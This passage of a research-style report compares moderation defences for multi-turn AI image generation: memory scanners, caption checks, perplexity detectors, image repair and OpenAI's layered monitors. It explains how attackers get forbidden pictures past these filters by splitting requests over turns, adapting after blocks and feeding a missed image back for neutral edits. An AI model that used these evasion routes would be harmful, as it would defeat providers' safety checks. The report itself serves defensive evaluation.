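| Caption check added | 26.7% | 24.7% | 47 | 44 |
| Caption check instead of image moderator | 41.7% | 36.0% | 25 | 24 |

The success rates don't support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the memory scanner is the most effective defence. Adding the caption check worked 1.0 point better than the scanner on VBCDE and 3.4 points worse on UnsafeDiff, with margins of error of about ±7 and ±10 points. In a precision-weighted average of the two results, the scanner leads by 0.6 ± 5.7 points, effectively a tie.

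Attackers needed more messages per unsafe image against the scanner than against the caption check on both prompt sets. The scanner also avoids generating images that would then be blocked, while the caption check covers content that never appears in the text. Replacing the image moderator with a caption check is clearly the worst option.

Zhao and colleagues didn't test the scanner and the added caption check together. If each stopped the same share of the attacks reaching it as it did when tested alone, the attack success rate would be about 23% on VBCDE and 18% on UnsafeDiff. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results suggest that such estimates are optimistic, especially against an attacker who can adapt to the full chain.

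LlavaGuard, the best single image filter in VisionFlow, had an attack success rate of 22.7% with no other moderator. On what is probably the same prompt set, the rate for the default pair was 21.3% with the scanner added and 24.7% with the caption check added. Neither rate differs from LlavaGuard's by more than chance could explain, so LlavaGuard alone did about as well as a chain that used OpenAI's moderation three times.

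A provider with a weak image moderator may therefore do better to replace it before adding another check. A stronger image filter and a memory scanner could then complement each other, because the filter checks the picture and the scanner checks the conversation. Zhao and colleagues did not report testing LlavaGuard in any chain, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

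## What the defences cost ordinary users

A filter that stops more forbidden images may also stop more harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues report how the memory scanner and both uses of captioning changed attack success, image similarity and the number of messages, but they give no false refusal rates. It is therefore unclear whether the scanner's modest benefit outweighs the inconvenience to ordinary users.

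Tests on single prompts and pictures give a rough idea. Jin and colleagues ran text filters on 10,000 harmless prompts and 5,750 unsafe ones, including 2,000 designed to get past filters. They ran image filters on 6,000 harmless and 5,439 unsafe pictures:

| Filter | What it checks | Unsafe content caught | Harmless content flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderator | Prompt | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with examples | Prompt | 76.6% | 6.7% |
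| GPT-4o, with examples | Prompt | 86.7% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI moderator | Picture | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| LlavaGuard | Picture | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | Picture | 86.4% | 2.9% |

OpenAI's moderator, which did the scanning in VisionFlow, flagged only about 14 of the 10,000 harmless prompts. A memory scanner built on it would probably refuse few harmless requests, although a whole conversation contains more text to misjudge than one prompt. The rate is low partly because the moderator is lenient, as it also missed more than half of the unsafe prompts.

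A stronger judge would probably make the scanner more effective, but it could also refuse more harmless requests. GPT-4o flagged 54.8% of the harmless prompts when its instructions contained no examples, and adding examples lowered this only to 28.7%. Newer models may do better. The monitor that Leng and colleagues built for picture stories flagged only two of 110 harmless sessions, but with so few sessions the true rate could be between about 0.5% and 6.4%.

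### Flagging unusual wording

Zhao and colleagues did measure false alarms for one other defence, which flags conversations whose combined wording is statistically unusual. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word after reading the words before it. A perplexity of 400 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between 400 equally likely words. The detector flags any conversation above a set threshold.

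This defence assumes that a request spread over several messages will read awkwardly when the service joins them. Ordinary refinement also produces awkward text. The lighthouse session, for example, jumps from a rocky coast to the time of day and then to a boat, which is red in one sentence and blue in the next.

At a threshold of 400, the detector flagged harmless requests about as often as hostile ones, or more often, so its performance was close to chance. At 1,000, it flagged hostile requests more often than harmless ones, but it missed over 80% of the hostile requests.

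The researchers made the harmless conversations by splitting ordinary image prompts the same way the attack splits forbidden ones, so both groups had the same choppy form. The test shows that choppy wording doesn't reveal intent, but it doesn't measure how often the detector would flag real users. The detector would probably be even less useful with a running summary, because the language model that writes the summary turns both harmless and hostile sessions into fluent text.

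### How false alarms add up

Suppose that a chain has three filters and each wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests. (The rates in this example and the next are invented.) If the filters make their mistakes independently, the share of harmless requests that at least one of them blocks is

1 − (1 − 0.02)³ ≈ 5.9%

Suppose a provider uses three filters that each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests. Together they would block 2% if they all made mistakes on the same requests, and 6% if their mistakes never overlapped. A filter chosen because it works differently from the others is therefore likely to block more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones.

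False alarms matter more when hostile sessions are rare. Take a million sessions, of which 1,000 are hostile, and a filter that flags 1% of the harmless sessions and 90% of the hostile ones:

harmless sessions flagged: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

hostile sessions flagged: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

share of flags that are correct: 900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8.3%

Catching every hostile session would raise the share of correct flags to only 9.1%. To raise it to half, the filter would have to flag no more than about one in 1,100 harmless sessions.

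Tests are rarely large enough to establish a very low false-alarm rate. The second version of Leng and colleagues' monitor flagged none of 990 harmless sessions. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would still flag none in a test of that size about one time in 20, and it would flag roughly 3,000 harmless sessions in a million.

The same effect appears in real data from social media. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts by hand and judged 2.7% of them unsafe. Four vision-language models with Bluesky's full policy in their instructions caught 58% to 67% of the unsafe posts, but only 31% to 55% of their flags were correct. On another set, in which 83.7% of the posts were unsafe, 87% or 88% of the same models' flags were correct.

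Gemini 3.5, the best of the four models on the random posts, wrongly flagged about 15 of the 973 harmless ones (1.5%). If only one post in 1,000 were unsafe, about 4% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates. It helped to add specific rules and exceptions to the policy, which roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged.

### Checking the same conversation again

A memory scanner checks the conversation before every picture, so a false alarm becomes more likely as a session gets longer. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless session of twelve turns would have an 11.4% chance of at least one.

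But the checks are not independent. The text on turn 12 contains most of the text from turn 11, and a moderator will usually give nearly identical texts the same verdict. Let hⱼ be the chance that turn j causes a false alarm in a harmless session that has had none so far. Over r turns,

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hᵣ)

Suppose, with figures that are also invented, that the first check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and each later check adds only 0.2%. The total over twelve turns is then 3.2%. The added risk comes from each new message and how it combines with the earlier ones.

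Evidence from text chat suggests that repeated checks can disrupt harmless use. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, tested a guard that rechecks a chatbot's answer after every sentence. It interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Na chose the threshold to stop harmful answers early, so a less sensitive one would cause fewer interruptions. The result doesn't show how many of the false alarms came from repeating the check, because it includes no rate for a single check at the same threshold.

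VisionFlow discards a blocked message, so the next turn starts from a conversation that has already passed the scan. If a service kept the message in its memory, the scanner would read it again on every turn, and one false alarm could block the rest of the session.

Reading the whole conversation can also prevent some false alarms. "Shoot the couple from above" sounds violent on its own, but it is plainly a camera instruction in a session about two people in a rowing boat. A scanner added after the input moderator can't prevent this false alarm, because any filter in the chain can block a request. The provider would have to give the input moderator the whole conversation or let the scanner overrule the moderator.

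### Delay and computing cost

Users with harmless requests wait for every check in the chain, while a blocked request stops at the first filter that catches it. The wait depends heavily on whether the moderator writes text. A classifier can return a verdict in one pass, but a model that writes an explanation generates it one token at a time.

Na compared the two approaches on the same graphics card. A guard that wrote out its reasoning produced about 238 tokens (words or parts of words) and took 10.12 seconds per verdict. Na's guard generated no text and took 0.068 seconds, plus 0.088 seconds if there was an image. Na's guard was slightly more accurate overall at judging chatbot answers but less accurate at judging requests, mainly those that consisted of images.

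*SHIELD* (2025), which puts a safety classifier in front of a vision-language model, reports times between these extremes. The measurements come from different hardware and tasks, so only the large differences are meaningful:

| Check | Time per check | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Small text classifiers | 0.02–0.03 seconds | Jin and colleagues |
| Guard without written reasoning | 0.07 seconds | Na |
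| Basic image classifiers | 0.14–0.21 seconds | Jin and colleagues |
| Classification with a small commercial model | 1.23–2.65 seconds | *SHIELD* |
| Guard with written reasoning | 10.1 seconds | Na |
| LlavaGuard | 12.6 seconds | Jin and colleagues |

LlavaGuard was the best single filter in VisionFlow, but a wait of nearly 13 seconds after every edit would be hard to accept in a conversation. Not all direct moderators are this slow, as SafeVision's developers report a time of less than 0.1 seconds.

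Zhao and colleagues give no timing for their caption check. At the speed of Na's reasoning guard, about 0.04 seconds per token, a 100-token caption would take roughly four seconds, and the text moderator could not start until the caption was finished. A faster model or a shorter caption would reduce the wait, but a shorter caption would also leave out more of the picture.

The price varies even more than the delay. *SHIELD* reports that its classification step costs a few cents per 1,000 inputs. Majumdar and colleagues spent $17 to $63 to run commercial models once over 4,000 posts, or about $4 to $16 per 1,000. The higher figures came from longer policies. Gemma 4, an open model, processed about 61 posts with images per minute when its instructions contained only short labels, and 49 with the full policy. The added detail reduced unnecessary flags but slowed the model by about a fifth.

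More computation doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms either. Nearly all of the reasoning guard's scores were close to zero or one, which left little room to adjust its threshold. When Na limited false alarms to 1%, the guard caught only about a tenth as much harmful content as before.

#### Stopping before the picture is finished

When a service blocks a finished picture, it wastes the computing used to make it. A memory scanner avoids this, as does a check partway through generation. Most image models start from random noise and remove it in steps. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a detector that checks the noise the model predicts at step 5 of 50. If it finds something unsafe, the service can skip the remaining 45 steps.

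The detector was right about 92% of the time. But when the researchers set it to catch 95% of unsafe prompts, it also flagged 26.1% of harmless ones in the test with plain prompts and 7.4% in the test with disguised prompts. At the same catch rate, OpenAI's moderator flagged 44.5% of harmless prompts in the first test and 34.7% in the second. It flagged far fewer in Jin and colleagues' test, but there it caught less than half of the unsafe prompts. The same moderator can catch more unsafe prompts or flag fewer harmless ones, depending on its threshold.

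Poor labels may explain some of the false alarms. The plain prompts came from I2P, and people who relabelled that collection for Jin and colleagues judged 36.3% of it harmless or irrelevant to safety. A detector that must catch 95% of such prompts therefore has to flag some harmless ones.

Stopping early saves only a limited amount of computing. If a service blocks 1% of pictures, it saves work on that 1% but has to run the check on all of them.

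### Privacy

An automatic memory scanner reads text that the service already uses to make the picture, so the provider doesn't have to collect anything new. Human review is more intrusive. In the example with a million sessions, reviewers who opened every flagged conversation would read 9,990 harmless ones to find 900 hostile ones. At two minutes per conversation, this would take 363 hours.

A second automatic check could spare most of those users. If it confirmed 5% of the harmless flags and 90% of the hostile ones, about 500 harmless and 810 hostile sessions would remain. Reviewers would open far fewer private conversations, and about 62% of those would be hostile. However, the second check would also clear 90 hostile sessions that the first filter had caught.

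Captioning a family photograph creates a written record that is easier to search than the photograph and may mention someone's health, religion or home. The provider can delete the caption as soon as the moderator has judged it, but then has less evidence to review if the user complains about a refusal. Memory scanning across several sessions has a similar problem, because the provider has to keep information after a chat ends. Storing a short risk score instead of the messages would reveal less, but a user would find the score harder to challenge.

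### Repairing a picture instead of refusing it

Users whose harmless requests resemble forbidden ones are likely to get most of the false refusals. *OVERT* (2025), a set of prompts for testing whether image generators refuse too much, found that excessive refusal was widespread among leading models. It also found that models that handled harmful prompts more safely tended to refuse more harmless ones.

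*SafeEditor* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proposes editing an unsafe picture instead of withholding it. The model receives the prompt and the finished picture, writes an assessment and, if necessary, makes the picture safer with as few changes as possible. It then checks the new version and can edit it again. If a provider banned blue boats by moonlight, the user might get the same scene with a red boat.

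The team compared SafeEditor with ordinary filters on pictures that GPT-4o had labelled safe. For prompts from *OVERT*, SafeEditor wrongly flagged 0.1% of the pictures, compared with 10.5% for LlavaGuard and 31.4% for ImageGuard, another image filter. LlavaGuard had flagged only 4.1% in Jin and colleagues' test, which suggests that its false-alarm rate rises when harmless prompts look risky.

The comparison favours SafeEditor because the test counts a picture as refused only if the model still rejects it after three rounds of editing. If SafeEditor changes a harmless picture unnecessarily and then accepts it, that doesn't count as a false alarm, although the user didn't get the picture they asked for. The prompt filter GuardT2I also had a false-alarm rate of only 0.8%, without editing anything. A low rate can mean that a filter flags very little, and this comparison doesn't show how much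 unsafe content each method caught.

A second test measured safety and closeness to the prompt together, using pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. PromptGuard and SAFREE, the two other methods, act before the picture exists by changing how the model handles the prompt:

| Method | Pictures judged safe | Match with the prompt (CLIP score) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 85.3% | 33.6 |
| PromptGuard | 96.9% | 25.1 |
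| SAFREE | 93.8% | 32.3 |
| SafeEditor | 94.4% | 32.6 |

SafeEditor removed about 60% of the unsafe pictures and kept the results close to what users had asked for. PromptGuard removed more, leaving 3.1% of pictures unsafe, but its pictures matched the prompts much less well. SafeEditor left 5.7% unsafe, so a provider using it would need a final check that can block pictures.

Repair also has drawbacks that a refusal doesn't. Each round of repair means generating another picture, and even a small change can make an image useless, as when a nursing teacher asks for a medical illustration of a wound and gets one without the wound. The provider should at least tell users that it has changed the picture, so that they don't mistake the result for the model's normal output.

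Another mild response is to send uncertain cases to a slower judge or a person. When Na's guard declined to judge the half of cases in which it was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%, and from 20.1% to 8.4% for cases with images. Most users would get a quick answer because only the doubtful cases would have to wait. Refusing a single turn is also milder than ending the session, which is harsh after one flag if fewer than one flag in ten is correct.

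In a conversation, the service has to correct the session memory as well as the picture. If the stored text still includes the request for a blue boat, the next harmless edit could bring the boat back, and the service would have to repair the picture again. The *SafeEditor* experiments use single prompts, so they don't show how well repairs last over several turns.

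## What commercial services use and how they perform

VisionFlow's filters are available to outside developers. OpenAI guards ChatGPT's image feature with different filters, including a moderator it trained for the task, so the VisionFlow results don't show how well ChatGPT's filters work. OpenAI publishes some results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models. It measured all the figures in those cards itself.

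### OpenAI's checks from request to picture

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI describes these checks:

| Check | When it runs | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check by a language model | Before the request goes to the image model | The request |
| Input monitor | Before drawing | All text and pictures sent to the image tool |
| Output monitor | After drawing | The finished picture |

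One model does both monitoring jobs. It takes text and images, and OpenAI trained it to reason about its content policies and the intent behind a prompt, so it is a direct moderator of the same general type as LlavaGuard.

The input monitor runs just before the image model, where a memory scanner would. It has enough information to enforce a ban on blue boats by moonlight whether the chat model sends the image tool a description of the whole lighthouse scene or only "Paint the boat blue" and the previous picture, which shows the moon. But OpenAI doesn't specify how much of the conversation reaches the tool, so the monitor could still miss something that only an earlier message contains, such as the name of the person in the boat.

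OpenAI has changed the design gradually. In March 2025, it already used a reasoning model to check finished pictures from GPT-4o, and the chat model could also refuse a request before image generation began. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) lists classifiers for the first check, while the September card lists a language model. The September card also adds the joint analysis of an edit's instruction and input picture. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*, so the results for 2.5 describe the previous version.

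### Two layers tested on the same pictures

For Images 2.0, OpenAI generated pictures from prompts designed to break its rules, and recorded which of the violating pictures each layer would have caught. It did this for the standard mode and for a thinking mode, which reasons about the request before drawing:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
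| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

These counts make it possible to calculate the correlation between the two layers' misses, which the VisionFlow results could not reveal. In standard mode, the image layer missed 87 of the 685 violating pictures and the prompt layer missed 156:

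both miss, if independent: 0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 2.9%, or about 20 pictures

both miss, measured: 27/685 ≈ 3.9%

r = (0.0394 − 0.0289) / (0.333 × 0.419) ≈ 0.08

In thinking mode, the correlation (r) between the two layers' failures is about 0.02, so they failed almost independently. In standard mode, the prompt layer caught 60 of the 87 pictures that the image layer missed. Text filters helped much less in VisionFlow, where adding one to an image filter lowered the attack success rate by only about three points.

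However, VisionFlow's attacker changed its messages after each block, while the prompts in OpenAI's test stayed the same. If a multi-turn attack got every message past the prompt layer and the image layer worked as well as before, the share of violating pictures that get through would rise from 3.9% to 12.7% in standard mode and from 12.5% to 23.1% in thinking mode. The increase would be smaller if the prompt layer reads a combined request instead of separate messages.

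The image layer's 87.3% catch rate may also be too high because of how the pictures were graded. OpenAI had an AI grader judge each picture ten times and used the consensus. If the grader and the image layer tend to overlook the same kinds of harm, those pictures are missing from the count of 685, and the true catch rate is lower.

#### Softening a request instead of refusing it

OpenAI reports that 99.1% of pictures in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode were safe or would have been stopped. Most needed no filter; in standard mode, 78% were acceptable as drawn, even though the prompts asked for something forbidden.

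Thinking mode generated far fewer violating pictures than standard mode because OpenAI trained it to turn a forbidden request into a safe one. Its filters then caught a smaller share of the remaining violations, possibly because these were subtler. The two effects nearly cancelled out, with 0.9% of all pictures in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode being unsafe and undetected.

*A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation, found similar behaviour in Google's Nano Banana Pro, which often changes a prompt to produce a milder picture. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, by contrast, tends either to block a request or to produce something highly toxic. On the T2ISafety benchmark, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's. Both models did badly on violent and disturbing content.

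Softening gives the user a picture they can keep editing, and it may leave the service with no refusal on record. A monitor that relies on past refusals to spot suspicious sessions would then lack that warning sign.

### Large differences between types of content

In September, OpenAI tested the two models behind Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, and the older Images 2.0 on another set of hostile prompts. Sunburst showed an unsafe picture for 1.09% of the prompts, Flare for 1.41% and Images 2.0 for 1.64%. Neither difference from Images 2.0 was statistically significant. Images 2.0 had scored 0.9% in April, so the rate also depends on the prompts and the grading.

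Sunburst's results varied considerably by policy area:

| Policy area | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

For sexual content, safety depended almost entirely on the filters. For wrongdoing, most prompts produced safe pictures without being blocked, which hides a weaker filter. The percentages for wrongdoing are consistent with 245 prompts, of which 213 produced safe pictures, 25 were blocked and seven produced unsafe pictures. If all 25 blocked prompts would otherwise have produced unsafe pictures, the filters missed seven out of 32, or 22%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 11% to 39%. The same calculation gives a miss rate of 0.6% for sexual content,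 so another filter would block very little more there but could noticeably reduce unsafe pictures of wrongdoing.

### What one more layer cost

The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no false refusal rates, so it is unclear how many harmless requests OpenAI's current filters block. The GPT-4o addendum from March 2025 does include them. OpenAI compared its prompt and output filters alone with the same filters plus refusals by the chat model:

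| Test material | Unsafe output: filters alone | With chat refusals | Harmless requests refused: filters alone | With chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations written by outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Prompts based on real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the testers' conversations, the extra layer reduced unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points and raised false refusals by 8.5. On the real-world prompts, both changes were only 0.3 points. The added false refusals therefore mainly affected harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones, which testers looking for weaknesses are more likely to write than ordinary users.

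The trade-off also depended on the subject. For erotic content in the testers' conversations, chat refusals lowered unsafe output from 2.9% to 2.1% and raised false refusals from 8.8% to 11.6%. This 2.8-point rise is a third of the overall rise in false refusals, so a provider could keep chat refusals for some subjects and relax them for others.

Some of this material probably involved several turns, since OpenAI describes it as conversations. But OpenAI doesn't separate the results by conversation length, so we can't tell from them whether the chat model was better than the other filters at noticing a request spread over several turns.

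#### A rule that ignores the wording

At the same launch, OpenAI refused all edits to uploaded pictures of children that were photographs or looked like photographs. A classifier labeled each upload as showing a photorealistic adult, a photorealistic child or neither. An attacker can't get around such a rule by rewording the instruction, because the decision depends only on the picture.

OpenAI set the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the photorealistic children, but 20% of the images it labelled as photorealistic children showed something else. It recognised only 77.6% of the photorealistic adults as adults, so some adults would have been unable to edit pictures of themselves. Such a strict rule may be worth the inconvenience where the possible harm is severe, but a similar rule for all violent or political pictures would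 stop much legitimate editing.

### Written descriptions and whole conversations

OpenAI has used a form of caption-based moderation for video. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company's safety models check written descriptions of the output scenes, along with the user's prompt, frames from the video and a transcript of the sound. The models check the descriptions as well as the frames, rather than instead of them, which was the better arrangement in VisionFlow. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not mention such descriptions.

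To test the filters, OpenAI generated videos with a version of Sora 2 that doesn't refuse requests. The filters blocked between 95.1% and 99.7% of the unsafe videos, depending on the type of content, and between 0.9% and 5.4% of the harmless ones. They were strictest on self-harm, where they blocked 99.7% of unsafe videos and 5.4% of harmless ones. For extremism and hate, they blocked 96.8% of unsafe videos and 0.9% of harmless ones.

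The results cover all the filters together, so they don't show what the descriptions contributed.

For Images 2.0 and 2.5, OpenAI also reviews whole conversations, but only for attempts to misuse biology, such as requests for diagrams that could help someone make a biological weapon. Reasoning models and human reviewers carry out the review. They also use the image monitor's findings, and OpenAI may suspend an account if it finds a continuing pattern.

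The review happens offline, so it doesn't delay each picture as a memory scanner would. It can still connect requests that look harmless separately, and suspending an account stops an attacker from starting a new chat on it. The delay in review matters more when an attacker wants a fake photograph of a real person, which can do harm within hours, than when an attacker needs many pictures over several weeks. OpenAI also mentions broader online and offline monitoring but doesn't specify whether this covers complete image conversations.

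### Harmless instructions for unsafe pictures

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested commercial editing services from the outside. Their benchmark, EditSafetyBench, contains 660 pictures, half of them safe and half unsafe, across 11 types of risk. They paired each picture with the same nine instructions, for a total of 5,940 pairs:

- Three neutral instructions ask for ordinary changes, such as better image quality.
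- Three risk-reducing ones ask the service to hide or blur sensitive content.
- Three unsafe ones ask it to make a picture more harmful or to help spread harmful content.

Because every picture gets the same instructions, the researchers can separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the wording. Nobody disguised a request or tried again after a refusal, so the test is not adversarial.

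The team ran the pairs on Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen image editor. The table shows the share of requests that the Google and OpenAI services blocked:

| Picture | Instruction | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Safe | Risk-reducing | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 86.9% | 81.5% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% |
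| Unsafe | Risk-reducing | 20.2% | 20.5% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 87.3% | 81.7% |

Across safe and unsafe pictures, Gemini blocked 87.1% of the unsafe instructions and GPT blocked 81.6%. The instruction affected blocking far more than the picture did. Changing the instruction from neutral to unsafe raised Gemini's blocking rate by 76 percentage points when the picture was safe, while changing the picture from safe to unsafe raised it by only 14 when the instruction was neutral. When the instruction was unsafe, the picture made almost no difference to either service's blocking rate.

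Yang and colleagues also report that Gemini blocked 14.0% of benign edits and GPT blocked 11.5%. These figures cover neutral edits to safe pictures and all risk-reducing edits, including those to unsafe pictures. For safe pictures alone, the averages are 10.9% and 7.0%, but even these pictures came from collections about risky subjects. On 200 everyday photographs, Gemini blocked only 3.6% of benign edits.

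#### Two versions of Qwen

The researchers ran the open model Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 on their own computers, where it blocked no requests. Alibaba's commercial service, qwen-image-edit-plus-2025-12-15, is based on the same model but blocked 6.8% of requests, presumably because of filters Alibaba had added.

Yang and colleagues' detailed results suggest that these filters work mainly on the pictures, although the researchers conclude that these, too, work mainly on the text. Alibaba's service blocked 11% to 12% of requests with unsafe pictures, whatever the instruction, and about 2% of those with safe ones. It seems to have checked the pictures and largely ignored the wording, though it caught few of the unsafe pictures.

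#### When allowing an edit is reasonable

A service may reasonably allow a neutral edit to an unsafe picture, such as when a newspaper wants to brighten a war photograph. The policies that Yang and colleagues surveyed also cover some of the study's 11 risks only weakly, especially self-harm and political content. GPT allowed 70.4% of the edits to unsafe political pictures, while Gemini allowed 34.8%. That gap may reflect differences in the services' rules as much as in what their filters can detect.

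Sexual content allows a clearer comparison because all the providers in the survey prohibit unsafe sexual images. In this category, Gemini allowed 65.2% of edits to safe pictures and 24.4% of edits to unsafe ones, the largest difference for any type of risk. GPT allowed 14.8% of edits to unsafe sexual pictures. Both services can therefore take the picture into account, at least for content that image filters have long targeted.

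The benchmark also records only whether a service returned a picture, not what the picture shows, so some of the allowed edits may have made an unsafe picture milder. That is unlikely to explain most of the neutral cases, since improving a picture's quality doesn't require removing anything.

### When each picture becomes the next input

Suppose a provider bans pictures of blue boats by moonlight, but its output moderator misses the one generated in the fourth turn of the lighthouse session. The user then asks the service to sharpen the image. In EditSafetyBench, Gemini and GPT allowed more than three-quarters of requests that paired a neutral instruction with a forbidden picture, as this one does. If the service judges requests mainly by their wording, it will probably return a sharper version of the forbidden scene.

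The same weakness matters before anything forbidden appears, because the picture can get closer to the forbidden content while the prompts stay mild. In UniSAFE, attacks on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 succeeded more often after a single edit than with one prompt, which is consistent with this explanation.

Checking a generated picture again when it comes back as input may help less than expected. OpenAI uses the same model to monitor the output of one turn and the input of the next, so if the model misses the blue boat the first time, it will often miss it when it checks the same picture again. The input check is more useful for uploads, which the output monitor has not checked, and for edits where the new instruction reveals what the picture is for.

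EditSafetyBench doesn't measure this build-up directly, because each test is a single edit to a picture chosen in advance. It also used a small OpenAI model that predates Images 2.5, so it doesn't show how well OpenAI's joint check of picture and instruction works. Researchers could extend the benchmark by feeding each result back as the next input and recording the turn on which a service first refuses. Running the same sessions with the earlier messages removed would show whether the service was responding to the conversation or only to the latest picture and instruction.
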